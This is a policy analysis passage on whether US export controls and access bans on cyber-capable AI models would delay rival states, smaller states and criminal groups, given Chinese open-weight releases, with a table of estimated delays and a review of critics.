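A ban on foreign users adds an identity check to these obstacles. Anyone who can defeat the model's safeguards can probably also pass as a permitted customer, perhaps after a month or two of preparation. The safeguards are already the main barrier for everyone else, so the ban adds little.

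### Publication and Khawam's argument

Controls on a developer have no effect once the developer has published a model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts this but thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, the places in a technology's supply that an authority can control. For weights, that means acting before release or controlling something else that the user needs.

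The American government can do little before release about the strongest open-weight models, since they are Chinese. So far it has also chosen not to restrict American ones. Tech Brew reports that a planned White House review of models' hacking abilities before release covers only closed models. Free-speech law would complicate any licensing of open releases. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building in First Amendment protections anyway.

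Chips are the best-tested chokepoint, though controls on them do nothing about files already online.

Hosting companies are a newer point of control. Interconnected describes how anyone could once download a Chinese model and sell access to it without dealing with its developer. Moonshot has since adopted a licence that leads hosting companies to make agreements with it. The American government could regulate such agreements, whereas the former official Peter Harrell doubts that courts would let it forbid the use of a freely downloaded file. A rule on hosting would chiefly affect users who can't assemble a dozen chips themselves, including most criminals. It would not reach hosting companies in countries that didn't join in, and users could still run smaller models themselves on much cheaper machines.

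### Estimated delays for three kinds of actor

The estimates below are inferences from the evidence above, and no source states them. They assume that the United States permanently bars foreigners from a new closed model on the day of its release, that Chinese developers keep publishing weights, and that the actor wants the model's full hacking ability, without safeguards. The delays are measured from the closed model's release.

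| Actor | Fastest route without the ban | Fastest route with the ban | Inferred added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state with strong AI developers | Its own developers' next model, 4 to 7 months | The same, up to 2 months later | 0 to 2 months |
| Smaller state that the developer would have approved for full access | Hosted access, at once | Download, 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months |
| Smaller state that the developer would have refused | Download, 4 to 7 months | Download, 4 to 7 months | 0 |
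| Criminal group that can't defeat the safeguards | Download, 4 to 7 months | Download, 4 to 7 months | 0 |
| Criminal group that can defeat them | Hosted access, within days | Hosted access under a false identity, within 2 months | 0 to 2 months |

**The rival state** gets nothing from an open release that it could not get sooner from its own developers. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after launch, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), and other Chinese developers have taken about as long. The ban delays such a state only if it makes distillation harder, and the upper figure assumes that the ban would remove most of what distillation saves. If the state can steal the weights, the ban adds no delay.

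The smaller state stands to lose most, but only if the developer would have trusted it with a version that has few safeguards, which usually means it is a friendly government. A control aimed at hostile states would therefore cause the longest delays for governments it was not meant to stop. The estimate of 4 to 7 months does not include time to find chips or a hosting company, which might take an agency with little experience another month or so.

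For the criminal group, the estimate depends on how well safeguards hold, and they have improved. A group that can't get past them has to wait for a downloadable model whether or not there is a ban. A group that can get past them will also manage to disguise itself, although a few may be good with models but bad at fraud, and those would have to wait.

Every row depends on the gap between closed and open-weight models, but the measured gap may not be the right number. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two questions. Testers usually ask how long ago the leaders were as good as the follower is now. An actor who wants today's best model needs a forecast of how long the follower will take to match it. The two answers agree only if the follower keeps pace, and new chip restrictions could make the future lag longer than the measured one.

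### What would change the estimates

Tighter limits on chips and distillation would delay Chinese models by perhaps three to six months, if the estimates of a nine-month lag are right. Criminals and smaller states would wait that much longer too, because they depend on the same releases. No other step the United States could take alone would delay them as much.

A joint American and Chinese halt to publishing new cyber-capable weights would do more. It would not delay a rival state with its own developers, but smaller states and criminals would have to wait until developers in a third country published such weights or until someone leaked or stole them. Old models would stay in circulation. Buyers of spyware who lost a supplier needed up to a year to find another in a market of about 40 makers. Far fewer companies can train a strong model, so a halt might delay these groups by six months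 to two years. This is a guess, because nobody has tried such a halt.

The two governments have moved a little in this direction. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, judged in July that both planned to rein in open-weight models. CNAS (2026) recounts a Reuters report from the same month that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access, including a possible ban on public release. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September. But the draft rules China issued in October did not cover technology that is already public, and they offered simplified licensing for other open-source exports. Neither government has agreed to stop open releases. Each also has a reason not to agree,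 since a country that stops publishing models leaves foreign customers to whoever continues.

Better security would matter most against the rival state. Stopping its spies from taking a finished model three months before release could add as much as ten months of delay, far more than a ban on access would. Better security would do nothing to delay criminals who were never going to break in.

With faster progress, a delay of the same length would leave the follower further behind. If task length doubled every three months instead of every 4.7, a two-month delay would limit the follower's models to tasks about 37% shorter than the leader's, compared with about 26% at the slower rate. Progress could also shorten the delay if Chinese developers used their own models to speed up research.

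### Whether the months are worth the cost

In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic makes the broadest argument for keeping a lead. It says that democracies must lead in AI, have a substantial advantage in computing power, and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Anthropic would gain commercially from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors, but its case for acting early doesn't depend on that. If abilities double every few months, an attacker who is two months behind faces defenders with noticeably better tools. A lasting control would also impose that delay on every new model. For open-source software, an extra month of delay reduces exposure by three to five percentage points, provided that someone has written the fix.

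Critics doubt that export controls would gain those months. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading and that American strategy leaves the industry in a precarious position. In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere. The estimates above mostly support the second answer. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the June order, which the government lifted after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

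Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping controls that fail and have serious side effects, and keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models of its own. That might win customers back from Chinese developers, but it would not keep anyone from downloading the less safe models.

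The critics are right about a broad ban on access. It would delay most hostile actors by two months at most, and for as long as it lasted it would shut out foreign security teams that follow the rules. Their argument is weaker when they extend it to all controls. Guarding unreleased weights is expensive and somewhat inconvenient for the developer, but it takes no tools away from defenders and could delay a rival state by more than any of the other measures would. Chip controls fall in between. They could cause a delay of several months for everyone who depends on Chinese models, including hospitals and small security teams that can't get into a programme like Glasswing.
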